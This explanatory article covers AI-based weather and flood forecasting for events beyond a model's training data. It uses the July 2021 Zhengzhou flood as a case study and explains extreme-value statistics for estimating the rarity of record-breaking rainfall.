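# AI decision support for extreme events beyond its training record

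## What does it mean for an event to lie beyond an AI system's record?

AI decision support for extreme events is the use of machine-learning systems to forecast floods, storms and heatwaves and to advise the people who must act on the forecasts. It includes neural networks that predict the weather, models that predict how high a river will rise, and language models that turn these predictions into written advice. All of these systems learned from past data. Most AI weather models were trained on about forty years of global weather, and at least one was trained on only fifteen. Emergency managers need help most when a rare event is coming, and some rare events, such as the July 2021 rainfall in Henan, China, have no equal in local records.

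Whether such an event also lies beyond an AI system's record depends on the data that system learned from, and a warning service usually runs several systems trained on different data.

### From observation to decision

Suppose heavy rain is approaching a German city. Berg (2026), in *How scientists measure the atmosphere*, describes how the national weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, first learns of it. Eighteen radar stations each register precipitation within 150 kilometres, more than 180 weather stations measure temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, and Lufthansa airliners sample a cross-section of the atmosphere whenever they take off or land. Even so, the observations leave gaps. Weather services fill them by combining the observations with a short-range forecast, a step that meteorologists call data assimilation. The result is the analysis, an estimate of the current state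 of the atmosphere, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the next forecast starts from it. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which serves 35 member and co-operating states.)

A weather model starts from the analysis and forecasts rainfall, wind and temperature on a grid, hours or days ahead. A flood model then combines the forecast rain with what is known about the soil, snow cover and rivers to compute flow or water depth. Someone then has to compare the result with a map of what lies in the water's path, such as roads, hospitals and tunnels.

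The next stage is the briefing, which meteorologists have long prepared themselves and language models have begun to help with. In October 2025 the China Meteorological Administration released Fenghe, a language-model service that draws on the administration's AI forecasts. Pack (2025) reports that Fenghe generates service content, makes inferences and decisions, and uses meteorological tools. China Daily gives the example of Fenghe advising drivers to avoid flooded highways. Some suppliers now sell or donate the whole chain as one system. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026) describes a platform for Djibouti that combines monitoring, forecast models, warning terminals and AI agents.

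By the time a forecast reaches the emergency manager who decides whether to close a metro line or order an evacuation, it has become a number, a colour on a map or a paragraph of advice. None of these shows how unusual the inputs were unless someone earlier in the process has added that information.

### How the models work, and what they learned from

A physics-based model divides the globe into small cells and solves the equations of atmospheric motion numerically, computing step by step how temperature, pressure, humidity and wind change in each cell. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another.

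Most AI weather models are trained on a reanalysis, usually ECMWF's ERA5, which reconstructs past global weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. They therefore depend on physics-based models for their training data and, in most cases, for the analysis from which each forecast starts. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI shifts the need for physics-based modelling but does not remove it.

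The basic recipe is short. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, the network f estimates the change over one step:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

The result goes back in as the next input. With steps of six hours, a fifteen-day forecast takes sixty passes through the network.

Run this way, the model gives a deterministic forecast, which is a single predicted outcome with no stated probability. Many such models were trained to minimise the average squared error, so they can underpredict extremes. Suppose a band of 100 millimetres of rain is equally likely to fall on either of two towns. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 50 millimetres on both, although neither town will get that amount. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* calls this effect blurring, because a safe, averaged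 prediction scores better in training than a sharp one.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, called members, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. If 10 of 51 members put a river over its levee, the raw estimate of that risk is about 20 percent. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI ensemble of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose 31 members start from slightly different initial conditions and use different sets of network weights from the training process. Because the members share a training record, all 31 could be wrong in the same direction, so close agreement among them is weak evidence that the situation is a familiar one. NOAA also runs a hybrid ensemble that adds 31 physics-based members. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace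 Hogsett* explains that such a mixture helps because the two kinds of model make different types of errors.

A forecasting system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. When it gives a 30 percent chance of a storm, for example, a storm forms about 30 percent of the time. The US National Hurricane Center checks the calibration of its own outlooks every year. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that the centre's two-day outlooks for storm formation were generally well calibrated, but that some of the lower probabilities in its seven-day outlooks were too low. This check needs many forecasts, most of which concern ordinary weather, so a system can be well calibrated over a season and still give a badly wrong probability for an event unlike any before it.

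Training records also differ more than the phrase "forty years of reanalysis" suggests. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) built its AI model, GEML, on Google DeepMind's open-source GraphCast. An earlier notice from the agency gives the training data as ERA5 for 1979 to 2016 and operational analyses for 2016 to 2021. According to Deutscher Wetterdienst's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026), the German model AICON learned from 15 years of weather analyses at a resolution of 13 kilometres and three-hour intervals. The German record is finer but shorter, so it contains fewer rare events. If a flood-producing storm has a 1 percent chance of hitting a given place each year, a 15-year record has about a 14 percent chance of containing one there, compared with about 35 percent for the 43-year Canadian record.

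### Who uses AI forecasts in 2026

These models went into operational use quickly. ECMWF put a deterministic AI model into operation in February 2025, the first global one at an international centre, and added a 51-member AI ensemble that July. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent over physics-based models on some measures, but the AI ensemble has a resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based ensemble that runs alongside it. The second version, in service since May 2026, also forecasts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

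National weather services differ in how much forecasting they hand over to AI. NOAA runs an AI model, an AI ensemble and a hybrid ensemble for global forecasts. For thunderstorms and flash floods, it relies on a numerical regional system with a 3-kilometre grid, introduced in November 2026, whose ensemble gives emergency managers the probability of a local flash flood. Canada uses its AI model to steer the large-scale pattern and a physics-based model to compute the small-scale processes behind heavy rain. Germany has run the AI model AICON alongside its physics-based model since March 2026. Zhao (2025), in *Growing AI role in weather forecasts*, reports that China uses Fengqing nationwide for forecasts some days ahead and has upgraded Fenglei, which covers the next few hours and targets downpours of more than 50 millimetres an hour. The British model FastNet is not yet operational. In Malawi,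 forecasters are testing a Norwegian AI model in a pilot project of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

AI guidance has come closest to evacuation decisions in tropical cyclone forecasting. The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in real time in 2025, and in that Atlantic season the Google DeepMind ensemble slightly outperformed the centre's official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes the forecasts for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

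AI models have often done less well on storm intensity than on track. For Isaias, the DeepMind model did worse on strength than the centre's blend of models. NOAA's AI model improved tracks but somewhat degraded intensity. Li, Gong and Cao (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"*, found slightly better typhoon tracks than ECMWF's physics-based model but a systematic underestimate of typhoon strength. However, one hurricane researcher whom Meszaros interviewed ranked the DeepMind model among the best of 2025 for both track and intensity. Weakness on intensity matters here because intensity is what makes a record-breaking storm stand out. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* warns more generally that AI models may perform less well during rare events and in conditions that differ from their data, and Beucler and colleagues cite evidence that they can fall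 behind physics-based models on unprecedented extremes.

### Four senses of "unprecedented"

The simplest case is an event that breaks a local record. A town whose rain gauge has never registered more than 120 millimetres in a day is about to receive 180. Such totals are common in other parts of the world, so the event may still resemble what a global model saw in its training data. When a model predicts such an event by learning from similar ones in other regions, researchers call it translocation. A flood model trained only on this river, however, may be outside its training data even when the weather model is well within its own. Anyone with a table of past maxima, such as the weather service, the operator of the flood model or the emergency manager, can see when a forecast exceeds the local record. But a forecast on a 25- to 30-kilometre grid can miss the local peak, and if the predicted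 total stays below the old record, the comparison gives no warning.

Prediction is harder when a value lies outside the range of the global training data, as with a cyclone whose central pressure is lower than any in the reanalysis, because the model must extrapolate. Only those who hold the training data can check for this, so the check falls to the developer or the weather service that runs the model. Comparing the storm with historical ones is less reliable. Beucler and colleagues note that ERA5 misrepresents the intensity of tropical cyclones, so a storm that has real historical equals may still be stronger than any in the training data. Checking only the model's output can also miss the anomaly, because a forecast that makes the storm too weak looks ordinary. The starting analysis may reveal the anomaly, though perhaps only once the storm is already strong, and a physics-based forecast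 for the same day offers an independent comparison.

An event can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, even when no single value is unusual. Moderate rain, a mild spell, deep snow and a high river are each normal in March in many valleys, but a flood model's training data may include no day with all four. An alarm that checks each quantity separately will miss this combination. The weather model is the place to check for unusual combinations within the atmosphere, and the flood model for unusual combinations of rain, soil, snow and river conditions.

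Ensembles are particularly weak at predicting combinations of conditions. Beucler and colleagues explain that developers often train them with a score that calibrates each variable on its own, which can leave the dependence between variables uncalibrated. Suppose a harbour floods when heavy rain and a high storm surge coincide, and each has a 10 percent chance. The chance of both is 1 percent if they are independent and 10 percent if they always occur together. An ensemble could therefore give the correct chance for each and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of a flood.

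In the remaining case, the weather is familiar but the place has changed. For example, water from a cloudburst no worse than one in 2015 might reach a metro extension that opened in 2022. Nothing in the data used by a weather or river model would mark the event as unusual. Engineers, transport operators and the emergency manager can notice the problem because they know what has been built and what it can withstand. A language model that writes the briefing can help only if it has access to that information.

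For levees and reservoirs, the design level serves as the record. In *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same area. When a far stronger event followed a weaker one, it nearly always did more harm. Kreibich and colleagues attribute this to management that had not planned for events of such magnitude, which exceeded the design levels of levees and reservoirs. In two cases, better governance and high investment lowered the impact of a more hazardous second event. These findings concern larger hazards, but the same mechanism applies to unchanged ones, because a flood of a size common in the global data can still be the first to overtop a particular levee.

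These distinctions matter to the person acting on the forecast because they call for different responses. Someone told that the forecast exceeds the local record has reason to distrust local experience, including their own, whereas learning that conditions lie outside the model's training data is a reason to distrust the forecast. If the metro extension is the new element, the forecast may be excellent, and the urgent task is to call the metro operator.

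What message should a system show its users when current or forecast conditions are more extreme than those in its data or do not resemble them? How can anyone check before a disaster that this message, called the novelty signal, will appear when it should?

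## What happened in Henan in July 2021?

Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China, gets about 640 millimetres of rain in an average year. On 20 July 2021 its main weather station measured 624.1 millimetres in 24 hours. The floods in Henan that month left 398 people dead or missing, 380 of them in Zhengzhou and the smaller cities it administers. These figures come from Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022), an interview with the investigators sent by the State Council, China's cabinet. The weather bureau had issued its highest alert five times before the city declared its highest level of response.

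### From the first forecasts to the red alert

Signs of heavy rain appeared about a week ahead. In *Evaluation of sub-seasonal prediction skill for an extreme precipitation event*, Zheng, Li and Liu found that the long-range ensembles of four out of five forecasting centres predicted the pattern of rain across the province with some skill at that range. But the largest forecast total was only about 20 percent of the 820.9 millimetres that fell at the wettest point from 19 to 21 July. Part of the shortfall arises because Zheng and colleagues averaged the members of each ensemble, which flattens peaks.

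According to *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* (2022), which traces the disaster through the organisations involved, Henan province started special flood-control work on 13 and 16 July, and a State Council working group arrived two days before the storm. Rain fell mainly on northern Henan on 17 and 18 July, and the investigators found that Zhengzhou's leaders took no decisive action on those days. The leaders assumed that rain in the north of China would not be very heavy and that the main danger lay in the Yellow River and the reservoirs.

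The storm's centre then moved south to Zhengzhou. On the night of 19 July the city's weather bureau issued a red alert, its highest, and forecast 100 millimetres of rain within three hours. Schools, businesses and gatherings should stop under a red alert, but Caixin's *How Historic Rainfall Overwhelmed Zhengzhou* (2021) reported that most companies kept their normal hours. One public servant who went to work the next morning told Caixin that she had thought it "just another rainy season that was slightly more severe".

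### 20 July

That morning national forecasters predicted a maximum of 150 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, according to *A Review of Research on the Record-Breaking Precipitation Event in Henan Province* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). The city's flood response was at Level IV, the lowest. Accounts differ on when it reached Level I, the highest. Caixin gives 17:00, when the change appeared on the city's social media account. The official notice, printed the next day in Zhengzhou Daily's *郑州全力以赴应对罕见特大暴雨汛情* (2021), gives 16:30.

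Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds* gives the investigators' times for the afternoon flooding of a road tunnel. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Subway Disaster That Killed 14 in Central China* reconstructs the metro flood from witness accounts and time-stamped photographs.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The city raises its flood response from Level IV to Level II | Zhengzhou Daily |
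| 13:00–15:00 | Over 90 percent of the deaths and disappearances in four hill cities near Zhengzhou occur | Zhengzhou Daily |
| 15:40 | The metro operator begins to close some station entrances | Sixth Tone |
| 16:00 | Water leaks into Metro Line 5 in many places | *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* |
| 16:00–17:00 | 201.9 mm of rain falls, a record hour for mainland China | Zhengzhou Daily |
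| 16:01 | The weather bureau issues its fifth red alert | Zhengzhou Daily |
| 16:16 | The Jingguang North Road tunnel closes, with floodwater already surging in | Sixth Tone |
| 16:30 | The city declares Level I | Zhengzhou Daily |
| about 17:00 | Floodwater breaches a wall at a Line 5 rail yard | Sixth Tone |
| 17:30 | Most of the road tunnel is under water | Sixth Tone |
| 17:46 | A Line 5 train that had stopped at a station continues towards the flooded section | *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* |
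| 18:10 | The metro suspends all service | Sixth Tone |

The rail yard lies in the open and connects to Line 5 through a tunnel. Its builders had put it on lower ground than the approved site, and part of its flood wall was so poorly made that it held back almost no water. When the driver reported water over the rails, the dispatcher told him to reverse. The train lost power after about 30 metres, lower than where it had first stopped, and 14 people died. The official account blames the dispatcher's decisions. *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident* adds that the dispatcher may have had no monitoring system to show him where the water was, and that no senior manager was in the control centre, although the emergency plan required one.

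Six people died in the road tunnel. China's State Council classed both the metro and tunnel cases as liability accidents, and *90 Henan officials punished over flood* (Hou, 2022) reports that investigators considered these deaths in particular avoidable. The metro and the tunnel drew most of the public attention, but far more people, 251 in all, died or went missing in the hill cities. Houses, roads and bridges had narrowed the streams there. In the village of Wangzongdian, where 23 people died or went missing, a road embankment across a gully held the water back and then burst.

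### How unusual was the rain?

Published rainfall totals for the day differ, mainly because they cover different periods. The 624.1 millimetres fell between 08:00 on 20 July and 08:00 on 21 July. The 617.1 millimetres common in news reports fell over three days, from 20:00 on 17 July to 20:00 on 20 July, according to DW's *豪雨之後鄭州出現嚴重內澇*. *Predictability and skill of convection-permitting ensemble forecast systems* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives 680 millimetres for a different 24-hour window. Two other figures for 20 July, 627.4 millimetres in *2021 年中國河南省鄭州洪災探討* (林, 許 and colleagues, 2021) and 778 millimetres in *IAHR comments on 2021.7.20 flood in Zhengzhou, China* (Lee, Cheng and Li, 2021), match none of these totals. The investigators and later research use 624.1 millimetres, which is the figure to compare with the station's earlier records.

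The three-day total is lower than the one-day total because the one-day window ends twelve hours later. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complex terrain causes global model prediction biases of 21.7 Zhengzhou extreme precipitation*, report that 548.1 millimetres of rain fell between 08:00 and 20:00 on 20 July. If all these figures come from the same station, only about 69 millimetres had fallen there in the sixty hours before 08:00 that day, an average of little more than a millimetre an hour. The earlier rain therefore gave people deciding that morning whether to go to work little warning of what followed.

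The station's previous 24-hour record was 189.4 millimetres, set in July 1978. The new total was 3.3 times as large, and the rain that fell from 16:00 to 17:00 alone exceeded the old 24-hour record. Officials called the rain a once-in-a-millennium event, although the station's data go back only to 1951.

Henan had seen such rain before, though. In August 1975 the remains of a typhoon dropped 1,062 millimetres on one station in the province in a day, and the flood killed more than 26,000 people. Lee and colleagues put the heaviest hour of that storm at 199 millimetres, almost as much as in 2021. The rain of 20 July was unprecedented locally, but records from elsewhere in Henan included a larger daily total. The city had not built for either storm. Its drainage plan aimed to handle 199 millimetres a day by 2030, and a designer of Line 5 told Caixin that the line could withstand a flood expected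 once in 50 years.

### Why the alerts did not lead to action

The investigators put much of the blame on the leaders' reliance on experience. Even after the red alerts, the city responded with routine measures and did not stop classes or business. The investigators also said that officials in many northern cities are similarly complacent, and that some newly appointed officials had never dealt with a major disaster. Zhengzhou's chief executive had taken office only shortly before the storm, according to *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident*.

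Poor organisation made this worse. The city had four separate command bodies for floods and related hazards. During the worst hours, its leaders were visiting trouble spots or stuck on the roads, and none was in the command centre overseeing the whole city. Under the city's own rules, a serious emergency at the Changzhuang reservoir should already have triggered a Level I response, but it did not.

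The red alerts were also not binding. Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Floods Teach Us* (2021) explains that a weather bureau can only recommend suspending gatherings, schools and businesses. A government body, usually the local flood-control task force, must give the order. Caixin found no public record of such an order in Zhengzhou on or before 20 July, and no rule in the city's flood documents that tied a red alert to a particular response.

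City regulations let the metro operator suspend service in extreme weather, but several people in the metro system told Caixin that in practice it needed government approval. A safety official at the company told the newspaper Southern Weekly that it could halt trains once water entered a tunnel or affected the power supply, but needed the city's consent to formally suspend service. By the official's account, the company could have stopped Line 5 from about 16:00, when the leaks began.

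The investigators found that officials then concealed 139 deaths and disappearances at various stages: 75 at city level, 49 at county level and 15 in townships and subdistricts. Caixin's *Zhengzhou Officials ‘Deliberately Obstructed’ Reporting of Deaths, Disappearances in Flooding, Report Finds* (2022) also covers this finding. More than a week after the flood, the local government had reported 97 deaths to higher authorities, about a quarter of the eventual 380. Anyone who trains or tests a system on past disasters needs the later figure.

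### Why the forecasts missed the rain

ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 100 to 200 millimetres of rain in a day, but placed it over mountains 200 kilometres northwest of Zhengzhou. Zhang and colleagues report that all 12 global ensembles in one international archive forecast too little rain for the province as a whole. The maximum rainfall predicted by the four best averaged about 37 percent of the amount observed over the same 24 hours.

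The models forecast the large-scale weather better. A high-pressure system over the western Pacific lay unusually far north, and Typhoon In-Fa moved across the East China Sea at only 6 kilometres an hour, about a third of the usual speed. Strong easterly winds between the two carried moist air inland for days.

The record rainfall depended on much smaller features. Three storm cells merged one after another, and the combined storm stayed over Zhengzhou for more than two hours. Opposing winds held it there, some flowing around a small low-pressure system and others coming off the Taihang Mountains. ECMWF's model put that low in the wrong place and so misplaced the rain.

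The China Meteorological Administration's regional physics-based model, which has a 3-kilometre grid, produced a better forecast. Its run from 20:00 on 19 July predicted more than 400 millimetres of rain within 20 kilometres of Zhengzhou station, though with the peak a few hours early. Zhang and colleagues report that forecasters did not consider this run when they issued the 150-millimetre forecast the next morning. The run from twelve hours earlier had put its maximum, 314.8 millimetres, near the mountains, so the newer result may have looked like an outlier.

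Researchers disagree about how much of the error was avoidable. Zhang and colleagues stress the limits of prediction because, in simulations with a high-resolution model, minute changes to the starting conditions led to large differences in the day's rain. Wei and colleagues blame part of the error on how global models treat mountains. Wind flowing over mountains creates waves that slow the air, and a coarse model has to estimate this drag because it cannot compute the waves directly. Wei and colleagues ran a global model with a 15-kilometre grid. With the drag included, it produced 604.8 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, compared with 548.1 observed, and placed the centre of the rain about 80 kilometres west of the city. Halving the drag cut the total to 368.4 millimetres and moved the rain northwest.

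That experiment used one model on one storm whose outcome was already known, but it shows that a fairly coarse global model can produce such totals. The total fell by nearly 40 percent when one uncertain setting changed, which is a good reason not to rely on a single forecast. Zhu and colleagues found that their ensembles had almost no skill at predicting heavy hourly rain at the exact location, and did significantly better when heavy rain nearby also counted.

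Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that has a similar error. Its average rainfall over the area on 20 July was 37 millimetres, close to the observed 41. But its rainfall at the storm's centre was at least 200 millimetres too low, and by late afternoon it placed the small low-pressure system about 200 kilometres too far north. An AI model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still have forecast much too little rain for Zhengzhou.

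### The same storm with AI models

Li and Zhao (2026) tested two AI weather models, GraphCast and FuXi, on the Henan storm and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Both AI models captured the large-scale causes: the strengthened Pacific high, Typhoon In-Fa and the inflow of moist air. GraphCast, the better of the two, located the rain more accurately than the physics-based model and, when started a few days ahead, also predicted more accurately how it developed over time. But GraphCast underestimated the total rainfall even when started at the onset of the event, and the physics-based model predicted the total better.

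One storm is not enough to rank the models in general, though GraphCast's mix of strengths and weaknesses would have mattered in Zhengzhou. A forecast that put the rain closer to the city would have drawn attention to the right place. But if it also predicted less than 189.4 millimetres, the leaders could have taken it as confirmation that the city had coped with such rain before.

### What a novelty signal could have changed

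The official forecast was far too low, and the alerts did not lead to action. There was also a failure of interpretation. Neither the investigators nor Caixin describes anyone telling the city's leaders that their experience no longer applied. A novelty signal is meant to give that warning, but its value would have depended on when it arrived.

On 17 and 18 July, an AI decision-support system would have had little evidence of what was coming. Forecasts made a week ahead put the three-day rainfall total below the station's one-day record. The large-scale weather pattern was uncommon but not new. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis that found it on 1.6 percent of summer days from 1979 to 2021, or one to two days in an average summer. An alarm triggered by this pattern would go off most years. Those two days called for ordinary preparation for heavy rain, which the provincial and national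 authorities had already requested.

The best opportunity for a warning came in the night of 19 July and the following morning. Checking the official forecast against the station's record would not have raised an alert, because the forecast of 150 millimetres was below the record of 189.4. Checking every available model run would have found one that predicted more than twice the old record close to the city. An alert could have made the forecasters examine that run and decide openly whether to set it aside, although it could not have shown that the run was right. If the alert had reached the city by 11:00, when officials were moving from Level IV to Level II, it would have contradicted their belief that northern rain is never very heavy. The worst two hours in the hill cities were still two hours away, but evacuating villages takes time, so an earlier alert would have been much more useful.

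Whether anyone would have believed the forecast depends on how often the regional model predicts 400 millimetres near a city and the rain does not come. If that happens several times each summer, forecasters would have had good reason to ignore the forecast.

By 17:00 rain gauges alone would have been enough, since one hour had brought more rain than any full day on record. That was too late for most of the victims in the hills, and the road tunnel was already flooding. The Line 5 train could still have been held, as it did not leave its last station until 17:46. By then the metro had known about leaks for more than an hour and a half, and water in the tunnel is a stronger reason to stop trains than a broken rainfall record. A manager in the control centre with clear authority to suspend service would have helped more than the gauge readings.

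For the same reason, a novelty signal would have done little about the ignored alerts unless it changed the minds of the people who could give orders. Zhengzhou has since made the alert more forceful. In August 2025 the city issued a red rainstorm warning that required a citywide shutdown (Ma and Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhengzhou Issues Red Rainstorm Warning, Hikes Emergency Flood Response Status*). With such a requirement, the alert on the night of 19 July 2021 could have closed schools and offices before the morning commute, even if the city's leaders still expected ordinary rain.

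## What can statistics say about an event larger than any on record?

When the July 2021 storm reached Zhengzhou, the city's weather station had seventy years of data, and no earlier day had brought even a third as much rain. Past frequencies are of no use for such an event. If no hour on record brought more than 100 millimetres of rain, the observed frequency of larger amounts is zero, and a forecaster relying on it would have to call them impossible. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore reject past frequencies as a baseline for judging forecasts of record-breaking weather.

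Extreme-value theory estimates the probability of an event larger than any on record from a curve rather than a count of past events. Statisticians fit the curve to the largest observations, use it to estimate how quickly the probability falls as events get larger, and extend it beyond the largest one. Engineers size drains and levees this way, and phrases such as "once in a thousand years" come from the same kind of calculation.

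### Yearly maxima and the return level

The usual procedure is to divide the record into blocks, normally years, and keep only the largest value in each. These values are the block maxima. A theorem from the first half of the twentieth century shows that if the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, settles into any stable pattern as the blocks grow, that pattern must be a generalized extreme value distribution (GEV). Under a GEV, the probability that a year's maximum does not exceed x is

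G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ marks roughly where the yearly maxima cluster, the scale σ measures how much they vary, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the probability of very large values falls slowly as the values increase, and there is no upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]} and the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, there is an upper bound at μ − σ/ξ, and larger values have zero probability.

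The return period of x is 1/(1 − G(x)), the average interval between years whose maximum exceeds x if the climate does not change. Solving for x gives the return level, the amount that goes with a return period of T years:

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

A 100-year storm has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year, so the chance of at least one in a century is about 63 percent.

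Consider an invented station whose yearly maximum hourly rainfall has a location of 40 millimetres and a scale of 12. Suppose it then records 201.9 millimetres in an hour, as Zhengzhou did. That is 13.49 scale units above the location. With a shape of 0.1, the square bracket in the formula for G equals 2.349, and raising it to the power −10 gives a yearly probability of about 0.0002, or a return period of about 5,000 years. Other shapes give very different answers:

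| Shape | 10-year level | 60-year level | 1,000-year level | Return period of 201.9 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 64 mm | 80 mm | 100 mm | none: the upper bound is 160 mm |
| 0 | 67 mm | 89 mm | 123 mm | about 700,000 years |
| 0.1 | 70 mm | 101 mm | 159 mm | about 5,000 years |
| 0.2 | 74 mm | 116 mm | 219 mm | about 700 years |

The four curves give similar estimates for the 10-year storm, where a station has plenty of data, but their estimates for a storm larger than any on record differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

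### Storms above a threshold

Keeping one value a year discards information, because the second-largest storm of a wet year may exceed the largest storm of a dry one. The alternative is to keep every separate storm above a threshold u. For a high enough threshold, the amounts by which storms exceed it follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). If a storm exceeds u, the probability that it does so by more than y is

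(1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ), with σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ)

The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV. If λ storms a year exceed the threshold on average, the return level is

x_T = u + (σ_u/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

At the invented station, with a shape parameter of 0.1, about 2.4 storms a year exceed a threshold of 30 millimetres. Sixty years of records then provide about 143 storms instead of 60 yearly maxima, and the return period of 201.9 millimetres is still about 5,000 years. Most of the added storms are moderate and provide little information about the far tail. A higher threshold leaves fewer storms, while a lower one includes ordinary showers that the theory does not cover.

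### Why sixty years of data are too few

With sixty yearly maxima, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.09 when the true shape is near zero. Using the 143 storms above the threshold instead hardly changes this error. An estimate of 0.1 is therefore compatible with true shapes from about −0.08 to 0.28. Rainfall of 201.9 millimetres in an hour would be impossible at the low end of that range and have a return period of less than 300 years at the high end. Distinguishing a shape of 0 from one of 0.1 with the usual degree of confidence would take nearly 200 years of data.

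Counting extreme years leads to the same conclusion. At the invented station, the expected number of years in sixty with an hour above 90 millimetres is about one if the shape is 0, two if it is 0.1 and three if it is 0.2. The probability of exactly two such years is then 17, 27 or 24 percent respectively, so observing two would barely help to distinguish the three shapes. Yet the choice of shape determines whether engineers treat the 201.9-millimetre hour as a 700-year or a 700,000-year event.

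These figures also depend on the assumption that all the maxima come from the same kind of storm. Summer thunderstorms may produce the maximum in most years, while the largest amounts come from a rarer type, such as a stalled storm fed by a distant typhoon. A curve fitted mostly to thunderstorms may then be badly wrong about the rarer type, and a longer record of thunderstorms would not correct the error.

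### "Once in a thousand years"

After the Zhengzhou storm, The Watchers (2021), a news site on natural hazards, described the three-day total of 617.1 millimetres as "once in a thousand years". A post published by the American Geophysical Union, AGU (2021), presented the thousand-year figure as a statistical finding. According to The Young Reporter's *At least 33 die and more than 3 million affected in Henan* (2021), officials in the province called the flooding the worst in 5,000 years. But in China Daily's *Experts Explain Cause, Duration of Rainstorms* (2021), China's chief forecaster, Chen Tao, called the thousand-year label improper because the country had only 70 years of rainfall data and does not rate rain in this way.

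Chen was right about the data. At the invented station, a return period of 1,000 years for the record hour corresponds to a shape parameter of about 0.18, and a return period of 5,000 years corresponds to 0.1. Seventy years of maxima cannot distinguish between those two values, so they cannot show which return period is more plausible or rule out much longer or shorter ones.

In *The most extreme rainfall erosivity event ever recorded in China*, Xiao, Yin and colleagues (2023) calculated far longer return periods for the Zhengzhou station. They studied the storm's power to erode soil, computed as the energy of the rain multiplied by its peak intensity over 30 minutes. They fitted a log-Pearson type III distribution, a three-parameter curve that hydrologists often use for floods, to 67 yearly maxima from 1951 to 2020, which did not include the 2021 storm. This gave a return period of about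 19,200 years for the worst day and about 53,700 years for the whole event. The paper also gives a formula for estimating return periods directly from ranked data, (n + 1)/m for the mth largest of n values. The largest of 67 values therefore has a return period of 68 years, and estimates beyond that depend on the choice of curve.

Return periods estimated from river flow are much shorter. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *A discussion on several hydrological issues of "7·20" rainstorm and flood*, analysed records from three gauging stations around Zhengzhou. The peak flow had a return period of about 30 years at one station, about 50 at another and more than 50 at the third. The one-, three- and seven-day flood volumes had return periods of about 100 years at all three. The hydrologists fitted a Pearson type III curve, which is common in China, and adjusted the fit by eye.

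The same storm can therefore have a return period of 30 years or 53,700, depending on what one measures and where. These results are consistent because a storm can drop an extraordinary amount of rain on one gauge without raising a river downstream to an extraordinary peak. The phrase "once in a thousand years" means little without a stated quantity, duration and place.

An extreme rainfall can also seem rarer than it is because people compute the return period for a place chosen after the rain fell there. Xiao and colleagues used data from 2,420 stations across China. If each station has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a thousand-year rainfall, then on average 2.4 stations will record one every year, so a thousand-year rainfall somewhere in China is an ordinary event. Neighbouring stations often share a storm, so the cases come in clusters, but this doesn't change the average.

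The South China Morning Post's *As China floods, lack of public debate holds back preparation* reported that return periods of a thousand and 5,000 years made people suspect officials of trying to minimise their responsibility. If the true return period could as easily be a few hundred years, the longer figure is a poor reason not to build for the next such storm.

An official rainfall estimate can change substantially after a single storm, as it did in Houston. Hurricane Harvey flooded the city in 2017, and NOAA included the storm when it updated its Texas rainfall estimates in 2018. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* that the estimate of 100-year, 24-hour rainfall rose by more than 3 inches (76 millimetres) around Houston. The new 100-year storm was about as large as the old 500-year storm. Houston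 has comparatively good records, so corrections are likely to be larger in cities with fewer rain gauges.

### Records in a warming climate

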